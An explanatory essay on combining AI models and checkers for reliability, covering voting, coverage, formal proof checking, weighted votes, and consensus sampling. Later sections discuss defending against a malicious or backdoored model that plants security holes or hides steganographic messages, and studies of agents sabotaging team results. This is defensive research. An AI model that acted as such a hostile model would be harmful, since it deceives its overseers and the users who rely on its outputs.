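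Multiplying failure rates this way doesn't work for two complex channels. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 10% of those and none of the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million, but the true chance that both fail is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if they failed independently, even though their failures on any given difficult demand are unrelated. To calculate the true chance, an engineer would have to know how much the channels' difficult demands overlap, which is hard to measure.

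Littlewood and Rushby's bound can be calculated without that information. It assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so shared difficulty can't raise the probability of failure above the bound. It requires only that A's failure on a given demand be independent of whether B has any fault, which is a fixed property of B.

The idea came out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a design as simple as the secondary system's might support a claim of perfection, though their figure of 1 in 100 is an illustration, not an assessment of Sizewell B.

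The same argument applies to a model and a checker. If the model is wrong on a fraction pA of tasks, and pB is the probability that the checker has any fault that could make it accept a wrong output, the caller acts on a wrong first output with probability at most pA × pB. This holds even if the checker's mistakes fall on exactly the tasks that the model gets wrong. But a second language model acting as a judge almost certainly has such a fault, so pB is practically 1 and the bound is no better than pA, the model's error rate without a checker.

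### When the two numbers are uncertain

Engineers can estimate pA by testing, down to about 1 in 10,000, if the test cases represent real use and someone can reliably tell correct results from wrong ones. For pB, they need evidence that B has no faults, such as a very simple design, a formal proof and tests without failure. If the final evaluation finds even one fault in B, they can no longer claim that B is perfect and must replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such a number.

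Doubts about one channel can also spread to the other. When A fails in testing, an assessor may start to wonder whether the designers understood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B too. Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely: pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002, or pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, but the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, 64% more than the product of the averages.

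Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the system has to do. They assume that the system always fails in that case, so the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

If C is 1 in 100,000, the total in the earlier example is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, improving the channels hardly helps, and only evidence against shared causes makes much difference. In Britain's civil nuclear industry, the lowest recommended claim for the probability of failure from such causes is also 1 in 100,000.

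Littlewood and a colleague, Povyakalo, later found a way to do without C by multiplying the claimed limits on pA and pB and adding the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. This works however the two beliefs are related, but it leaves a 15% doubt, and the method sets no limit on the failure rate if that doubt turns out to be justified.

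### False alarms and the need for a safe state

If either channel can shut down a reactor, either can also do so needlessly. Adding B therefore makes a missed shutdown less likely but a needless one more likely. Situations that require a shutdown are rare, which helps keep missed shutdowns rare, but a false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that B has to be very unlikely to raise false alarms unless they do little harm.

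Sizewell B has a safe state, so a false alarm loses only electricity and money, but an aircraft in flight can't switch itself off. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a *monitored architecture*, in which a complex channel performs all the system's functions and a simple monitor raises an alarm when it detects a violation of a safety property. Other systems then ignore the faulty channel, and one of them must take over its job. The product rule still applies, with A's failure rate in place of pA and an allowance for sensors that both channels share.

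When there is no backup, acting on an alarm can do more harm than the fault itself. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. Its monitoring software classed roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, registered a failed data connection, and reset it. The readings were correct, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were struggling to recover.

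Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

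For an AI system, a false alarm means rejecting a correct output. If the task can wait, as with a mathematical proof or a software update, the system can safely return nothing, and the only consequence is that it has to try again or a person has to spend time on the task. A self-driving car that rejects every manoeuvre its model proposes still has to do something, so it needs a Simplex-style reserve controller.

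### With a perfect checker, one success is enough

When returning nothing is safe, the caller can go on trying. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. All N attempts fail with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so the chance of getting at least one correct output is

1 − (1−p)ᴺ.

At p = 10%, 10 attempts give a 65% chance of success and 30 give 96%. Even at p = 1%, 300 attempts give 95%. The caller can stop at the first accepted output, which takes 1/p attempts on average if there is no limit on attempts.

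Checking outperforms voting by the most when the replicas are weak. If there are two possible answers and each replica is right 40% of the time, adding votes makes the result worse. With a perfect checker, five attempts produce a correct answer 92% of the time, and 101 attempts practically always do.

With more attempts, wrong outputs have more chances to get past an imperfect checker. On Littlewood and Rushby's worst-case assumption, the upper bound on the probability of acting on a wrong output rises from pA × pB for one attempt towards pB for very many. It can't exceed pB, because a perfect checker would stop every wrong output.

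The formula also uses the same p for every task, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in half of a set and no chance on the others, its average success rate is 10%, but 30 attempts per task solve just under 50% of the tasks, not the 96% that the formula gives for p = 10%. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one of N outputs is correct. More attempts raise it only towards the share of tasks that the model can solve at all.

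### Thirty attempts, counted two ways

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how much of this potential a vote captures. They tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on five sets of questions with definite answers. Each team consisted of up to 30 agents running the same model, which answered separately. The researchers compared coverage with the accuracy of a *plurality vote*, which returns the most common answer whether or not it has a majority. These are the averages over the 13 models:

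| Questions | One agent correct | Vote of 30 correct | At least one of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same type, larger numbers) | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

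On GSM8K, a vote among thirty agents did no better than one agent, although in more than half the cases at least one of the thirty had the right answer. The right answer lost the vote because a wrong answer was more common.

Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that more votes can't fix this. Each reply to a question can be scored +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is one particular wrong answer, and 0 if it is anything else. The correct answer gets more votes than that wrong answer when the scores add up to more than zero. The average score per reply, δ, is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of that wrong answer.

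If δ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its average, shows that the correct answer fails to beat the rival with probability at most

exp(−Nδ²/2).

With probabilities of 40% and 30%, for example, δ is 0.1, and after 1,000 votes this comes to less than 1%. The same argument applies to every rival, so the correct answer almost certainly wins a large vote if it is the model's most common answer. If some rival is more common, δ is negative for that rival, and the correct answer almost certainly loses. The accuracy of a large vote therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Coverage approaches the share on which the model ever gives the correct answer, which is at least as large.

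The theory fitted the data closely. The researchers estimated from the replies how often each model gave each answer to each question, and used those estimates to predict the accuracy of votes of every size. Across 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average.

They also made Qwen2.5-7B sample more randomly. Across three sets of questions, the coverage of 30 attempts rose by 8 to 14 points, but the vote's accuracy stayed within about 2 points of a single agent's. The extra variety was mostly new wrong answers, so the occasional new correct one helps only a caller who has a checker to find it.

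The results in the table are weaker evidence against voting in general than they appear, because the models were prompted to answer first and explain afterwards. That order lowers accuracy and makes a model repeat the same mistake. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering anyway, as models do in self-consistency, and for them voting among 30 agents scored 7.2 and 2.8 points higher than a single agent.

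Coverage also differs from the accuracy a real system would achieve, because the researchers counted correct answers with an answer key, which a caller doesn't have. On multiple-choice questions, coverage includes lucky guesses too. To benefit from coverage, the caller needs a checker that can recognize a correct answer without already knowing it.

### Proofs: when a small program can check the answer

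Mathematics has such a checker. In a *formal proof*, the author writes every definition and step in a language that a computer can process. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq then tests whether each step follows by fixed logical rules. This checking is mechanical, even though the proof may take a brilliant idea to find and run to millions of lines. Only a small part of the checker has to be correct, and Kleppmann notes that this part can itself be verified.

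In November 2026, AI models produced two such proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc, and the *permanent* is ad + bc. A fast method exists for calculating the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that none exists for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. Complexity theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP.

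Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations grows at least as fast as exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k ln n), so both bounds eventually exceed it, and either proof settles the conjecture.

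Voting would have worked poorly on these outputs. The two theorems aren't identical, so an exact comparison would have counted them as a disagreement. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar, so even a match would have been weaker evidence than two unrelated arguments. A proof checker avoids both problems. Each proof comes with a Lean version, which Aaronson says certifies its correctness well beyond what journals normally require, so either proof alone would have settled the conjecture just as well.

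Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it was given. The guarantee covers every step, whoever or whatever wrote it, provided that the checker has no relevant bug and the computer runs it correctly. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out, it doesn't cover whether the formal statement expresses what the accompanying paper claims, so someone has to compare the two.

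A caller worried about bugs in the checker can use several checkers. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written ones, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. If the caller requires all of them to accept, an invalid proof gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts it. This also uses replication, but it replicates the checker, so the caller still needs only one proof.

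Another Anthropic project shows how little a person may have to read. Claude wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The result is 13 million lines of Lean, according to NDTV. Anthropic reports that humans wrote only one line, the statement of the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote and proved thousands of intermediate statements. A mistake in one of these could waste time, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean would reject any step that didn't follow.

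### Proofs about software

A similar check can replace some of the trust that users place in a program's developers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with Theorem, a software verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

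Fuzzing is also a check, but it covers only the inputs it tries. Claude converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then proved that the programs wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 33 for each machine instruction in a typical program. The proof checker Rocq checks them automatically, so nobody has to read them.

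Failed proofs were also useful, because a program that can crash can't be validly proved crash-free. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs and then proved the property for the corrected program, much as a recovery block tries another version after a failed test.

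The guarantee is precise but narrow. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that it covers 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, and that each proof holds only for its stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs are single-threaded, compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a mathematical model of Linux. An image decoder with such a proof won't crash under those conditions, but it could still produce the wrong picture.

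Ruling that out takes a specification of the correct output, which is longer and harder to write than "does not crash". Google DeepMind used such a specification for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Its Gemini agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program matches the specification, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes. People still helped to draft the specification and reviewed the 1% of the code that an agent had flagged.

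## The case for using the best single model

Most answers from a language model can't be checked with a proof checker or a test suite, so the caller has to either combine several answers or rely on one model. The case for one model is that models differ in ability. If the caller knows which model has the best record on a task, adding the other models' answers may help little and can reduce accuracy.

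### When two weaker models outvote a better one

Suppose a caller puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to three models. Model A is right on 95% of them. Models B and C are each right on 80% and make exactly the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same data. A's errors are unrelated to theirs. The expected results are:

| B and C | A | Questions | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 760 | right |
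| right | wrong | 40 | right |
| wrong | right | 190 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | wrong |

B and C always agree, so they decide every vote, and the trio is right 80% of the time, whereas A alone would have been right 95%. When the vote splits two to one, A is outvoted, yet it is right in 190 of 230 cases.

Even if the models' errors were unrelated, a majority vote of all three would not improve on A alone. B and C would both be right on 64% of questions. Exactly one of them would be right on another 32%, where A's answer would settle the vote. The majority would then be right on 64% + 32% × 95% = 94.4% of questions, slightly less than A's 95%.

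Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, gives the general reason. Adding a weaker model to a stronger one can rescue questions that only the weaker model gets right, a share r of the total. It can also damage questions that only the stronger model gets right, a share d. If the stronger model's accuracy is higher by Δ, then

d = r + Δ.

For A and B, r is 4%, Δ is 15% and d is 19%. A vote rarely changes the result where both models are right or both are wrong, so combining them helps only if the fraction of the 4% that the vote corrects is more than 4.75 times the fraction of the 19% that it gets wrong. If the models were equally accurate, the first fraction would only have to be larger than the second.

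### Extra cost and misleading support

Extra models also take money and time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists the drawbacks of teams as communication overhead, slow members that hold up the rest, and higher spending on computing and energy. If each of three models has an independent 5% chance of replying late, a system that waits for all three is late about 14% of the time. Stopping after two matching replies reduces the delay. The same money could pay for a better model, although in MAKER many votes from a small model were cheaper than using a larger one.

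A vote can also make a mistake look well supported. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of ten AI judges, eight of which prefer the same response. Three of the eight share a blind spot. If those three amount to one opinion, the response has six independent supporters rather than eight.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem for which four models all gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The expected answer was the same quantity expressed per gram, 11.44 kilojoules. All four had followed the convention of reporting it per mole. A single model could have made the same mistake, but no other models would have appeared to confirm its answer.

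### How often a vote beats its best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) audited majority votes among 30 language models. Kim sampled 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and kept the 356 for which a program could extract an answer from every model. Kim then formed every possible group of two, three or four models, including 4,060 trios. A trio's vote was correct if at least two of its members answered correctly.

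In every group, at least one model correctly answered a question that the group's best model missed, but voting beat the best model in only 9.98% of trios.

In that comparison, the "best" member is whichever scored highest on the same 356 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 80% can easily score 78% or 82% on a sample that size, so the highest of three scores is often partly luck. A caller also has to choose a model before seeing the results. Kim therefore also picked the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, using 20 random splits. On average, the vote beat that member in 18.71% of trios. This figure is fairer for a caller who chooses by past record, although some of the increase over the first comparison may come from noisier scores on fewer questions.

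Both figures include trios of one strong model and two weak ones, which a careful developer would avoid. The 144 discarded questions might have favoured voting, because they were harder and caused more disagreement. But when Kim scored each trio on all the questions for which its three members gave readable answers, the vote beat the best member even less often, in 8.05% of trios. Kim again chose the best member using the same questions used for scoring.

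Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 455 trios drawn from 15 models. On average, a vote among the three models scored 10 percentage points below the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. In a narrower group of six models, with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%, combining three different models beat combining three answers from the group's best model by 2.7 points on average. This supports mixing models of similar quality, but the gain is small.

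In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models either voted or first discussed each question for four rounds. These are their scores on 100 questions from each test:

| Questions | Majority vote | Discussion, then vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
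| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% |

Each test had only 100 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little. By that standard, the discussion teams came close to their best member on four tests, but the plain vote fell well behind on most of them.

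### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 276 correctly (90.5%), while a majority vote of all 15 models got 257 right (84.3%). At least one model was right on 300 of the questions (98.4%).

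Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no voting rule can recover them without supervision. The 98.4% is weak evidence that the models know the answers, because 15 independent random guesses would include a correct one on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of four-option questions. Several of the hardest questions also referred to a document that the models had not received, so correct answers to those may well have been guesses.

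Comparing the vote with the best model, Gemini, is more informative. Gemini was significantly more accurate than every other model, so its lead was probably not luck. Eleven of the 15 models scored below the vote, but each one's answer counted as much as Gemini's. When several models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option, so that option gained votes that could have been split among several.

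### Weighting the better models more heavily

The vote still did much better than picking one of the 15 models at random, which would have scored 74.6% on average. Relying on the best model only works if the caller can identify it.

One alternative is to choose a model for each question. Chen tested four automatic routers for this, but the most successful achieved only 9% of the possible gain over the best single model. Another router, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, picked the overall best model for every question.

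A caller who knows roughly how accurate each model is can use a weighted vote instead. For two options and independent errors, the best weight is the logarithm of a voter's odds of being right, a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) re-examines. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend it to K options. A model with accuracy x gets the weight

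ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x)).

With two options, model A from the earlier example gets a weight of ln 19 = 2.94, while B and C get ln 4 = 1.39 each, or 2.77 together. A therefore decides every question alone. If A's accuracy fell below 94.1%, B and C could outvote it when they agreed.

With four options, A's weight is 4.04, but B and C have a combined weight of 4.97, so they outweigh A when they agree. Their agreement counts for this much because two independent models seldom pick the same one of three wrong answers. If the wrong answers are equally likely, this weighted vote is right 96.9% of the time, compared with 95% for A alone. Ai and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the weighted vote is more accurate than every member unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

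Shared errors undermine this advantage. On the Colombian questions, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the four options protected the caller much less than the calculation assumes. The weights also require measuring each model's accuracy on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues can instead estimate accuracy from how often models agree, and their methods beat plain majority voting in their tests, but with this approach models that share mistakes may appear more accurate than they are.

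### Learning how to combine forecasts

Forecasts contain more information than votes, because each model states a probability. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main test used 94 questions resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes.

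Douven compared simple averages with two methods that learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine the forecasts. The comparison used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 forecasts | 0.313 |
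| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression (one weight per model) | 0.241 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. The logistic regression gave negative weights to nine of the 15 models, so a higher forecast from one of those lowered the combined probability. Larger weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the rest, not to the most accurate models, so a poor forecaster with unusual errors can be useful.

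The practical gain was small, since only the logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and only slightly. It did better than the plain average on 46 of the 94 questions, fewer than half, so its advantage came from large improvements on a few.

The study also shows that a model's past ranking can be a poor guide to its later one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on Douven's original 208 questions, many of which were resolved before its training cutoff, but ninth on the 94 later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 14th to sixth. Douven notes that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

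### Letting different models discuss the answer

Models can also exchange reasons before settling on an answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this with three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models had four tasks:

- estimating the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs
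- rating 100 machine-learning papers, half of which a conference had rejected
- detecting hidden sabotage in 50 records of an AI agent's work
- forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup

Each model first answered alone. Groups of three models, one from each company, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. Each model saw its own first answer and reasons but learned the others' views only through the conversation.

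In all four tasks, the answer the group agreed on was more accurate on average than the mean of its three first answers. For the jars, discussion reduced the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models one another's estimates without a conversation helped less. Discussion brought no significant improvement in groups made up of three copies of one model, which the researchers tested on the jars and some of the papers.

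The best single model beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks when the researchers averaged its separate answers. Gemini won on jars and football, and Claude on papers. Claude was also ahead on detecting sabotage, but not significantly. A caller who chose Gemini for its success with jars would have had the least accurate of the three models for that task. Mixed discussion is therefore most useful when the caller has no record of how the models perform on similar tasks.

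Pappu and colleagues studied why a team may do worse after discussion than its best member would alone. In one task, a team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had all the expert information. The team's error was 79% higher than that agent's, and telling the others who the expert was did not help. In the transcripts, agents proposed a middle position instead of accepting the expert's ranking. This tendency to compromise also limited the damage from an agent instructed to sabotage the result, which is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy when a member might be hostile.

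### A good record and a particular answer

Even a model with a reliable record can do badly on some kinds of questions, because overall accuracy is an average. Suppose 95% of the questions on a test are routine and the rest are unusual, and a model correctly answers 98% of the routine ones and 38% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but someone who asks it an unusual question will probably get a wrong answer.

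A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions, the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Gemini's 90.5% on the Colombian multiple-choice questions is likewise a poor guide to its written legal answers, which scored 0.447 out of 1 for factual agreement with experts' answers. That score isn't a percentage of correct answers, but it gives a lawyer no reason to trust a particular written answer without checking it.

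Better grounds for relying on a single model would be its results on similar cases, using the same model version and the same kind of question, answer format and source documents. These cases should be newer than the model's training data and separate from those used to choose the model, and someone competent must grade the answers. Even if the model makes no errors, it takes about 300 representative cases to be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%. An unusual kind of case needs its own sample.

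The caller can narrow the group further with a signal available before acting, such as how often repeated samples agree. Chen asked GPT-5-nano each question five times. Correct answers had higher agreement than wrong ones in about 90% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But how well agreement predicts correctness depends on the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which compared eight candidate answers to each medical question, unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on one standard test and 79.0% of the time on a test of expert-level questions. Before relying on agreement, a caller has to measure how often unanimous answers are right on its own kind of case.

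## The case for abstaining unless the models agree

A system that combines models can also *abstain*, leaving the task to a person or a fallback. An output is safer if several models would have produced it, as long as some of those models are trustworthy, even if nobody knows which ones. If only one model would have produced the output, the system abstains, because that model may be faulty.

This approach is meant for harms that a checker can't find. A corrupted model could plant a security hole in a program that works, or hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, a technique called *steganography*. Although studying the picture may reveal nothing, a system can calculate how likely each model was to produce exactly that picture, and a large difference between the models is a warning.

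### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the idea to a program that learns to act like a person, the *demonstrator*. The program learns while it works and can't start again after a mistake. It begins with a list of possible *policies*, each giving the probability of every action in every situation, and assumes that one of them describes the demonstrator. Each policy starts with a weight. When the demonstrator acts, policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The updated weight is called the *posterior weight*.

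At each step the imitator does three things:

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to it.
3. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

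If one kept policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the minimums are 0.4 and 0.3. The imitator takes the first action 40% of the time and the second 30%, and it asks the remaining 30% of the time.

Suppose the demonstrator's true policy is among those kept. The minimum for an action then can't be higher than d, the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. The imitator can also arrive at the action by asking, which it does with probability θ. The total chance of the action is therefore at most

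d + θd = (1 + θ) × d.

If the demonstrator makes a certain blunder 1 time in 1,000 and the imitator asks 10% of the time, the blunder happens at most 1.1 times in 1,000. The imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

These factors multiply over many steps, so small increases can compound. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so asking becomes rare. They also prove that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it would have been unlikely enough under the demonstrator, but their bound falls very slowly as the event gets rarer.

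This fails if the true policy is not in the set. Suppose the demonstrator would never keep driving in some situation, but every policy in the set assigns at least a 90% probability to doing so. The imitator then keeps driving at least 90% of the time and seldom asks. If the true policy's starting weight is w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. With w at 1 in a million and α at 1 in 100 million, that is 1%. A smaller α is safer, but dividing it by ten makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger. The true policy must also be on the list from the start, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

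It was on the list in their demonstration, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with 531,441 possible policies. At one point, the kept policies gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client quit. About 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of them.

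### The same idea in copyright

In the imitator, wrong policies lose weight as evidence comes in. A system that combines finished models can't rely on this, because a corrupted model may stay corrupted without anyone noticing. The method for such systems developed from work on copyright.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted a model that could learn from protected works without reproducing them. They split the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each. Call the models' probabilities q₁ and q₂. The combined model gives each output y the probability

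min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. Z is the models' *overlap*. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common.

If a novel is only in the first half of the data, the second model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it. The combined model's chance of doing so is at most q₂(y)/Z, where Z is the overlap between the two models, so an overlap of 0.5 at most doubles this tiny probability. Vyas and colleagues give the example of two models that each recite a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Taking the minimum of their probabilities removes both texts and keeps everything else.

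For images, the researchers used a related method that samples from a model trained on all the data, and samples again if the image is far less likely under either of the models trained on half the data. The method rejected 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 it accepted copied either of two pictures they had planted in the training data.

### How consensus sampling works

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends this to models that may be hostile. Suppose a system samples an output from one model, and a second model was at least as likely to produce it. Releasing the output is reasonable even if the first model is malicious, because the second model alone would have produced it at least as often.

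The general method, *consensus sampling*, works with k models. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks one of the k models at random and samples an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. It releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.
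4. If it doesn't release the output, it starts another round. After R rounds without a release, it abstains.

Using only the s lowest probabilities excludes the k−s highest, which hostile models could have inflated. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens, so the operator needs access to those. The guarantee also assumes that no model can misreport them.

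The method will sometimes discard an excellent answer that only one model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model that found it could also be malicious. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that became a US standard and turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

### Why the risk stays low

For any output y, let M(y) be the average of all k probabilities and L(y) the average of the s lowest. Each round samples y with probability M(y) and then releases it with probability L(y)/M(y), so the chance that a round samples and releases y is L(y).

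Now take any group of s models. L(y) can't be higher than the group's average probability for y, because L(y) uses the s lowest numbers available. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that one round releases something unsafe with a probability no higher than the group's average risk. This is true of every group of s models, including the safest one. With at most R rounds,

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models.

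The operator doesn't need to know which models are safest, or even what counts as unsafe, because the argument works for any set of outputs. Unlike the usual calculation for majority votes, it also doesn't require the models to fail independently. But if the s models share a flaw, their average risk may be high.

Suppose three models can give two safe outputs, a and b, or an unsafe one, u. Models 1 and 2 are trustworthy and Model 3 is hostile. With s = 2, the numbers are:

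| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of lowest two | Released if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| b | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.299 | 0.1995 | 67% |
| u | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.334 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

The system samples u in a third of rounds but almost never releases it. Each round releases an output with probability 0.25 + 0.1995 + 0.001 = 0.4505. If R = 4, the probability that none of the four rounds releases an output is 0.5495⁴, or about 9%. The other 91% of the time, the system returns an output, which is unsafe with probability 0.001/0.4505. The overall chance of an unsafe output is therefore about 0.2%, below the guaranteed limit of 4 × 0.1% = 0.4%.

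### What one trustworthy model can secure

The choice of s changes the result completely:

| Models assumed safe | Safe output | Unsafe output | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| s = 2 | 90.7% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| s = 3 | 66.6% | 33.4% | 0% |

With s = 3 the system releases whatever it samples, so it is a plain mixture of the three models. With s = 1 it uses only the lowest probability that any of the models gives each output. Model 3 gives a and b zero probability, so the system can release only u, to which all three models give some probability.

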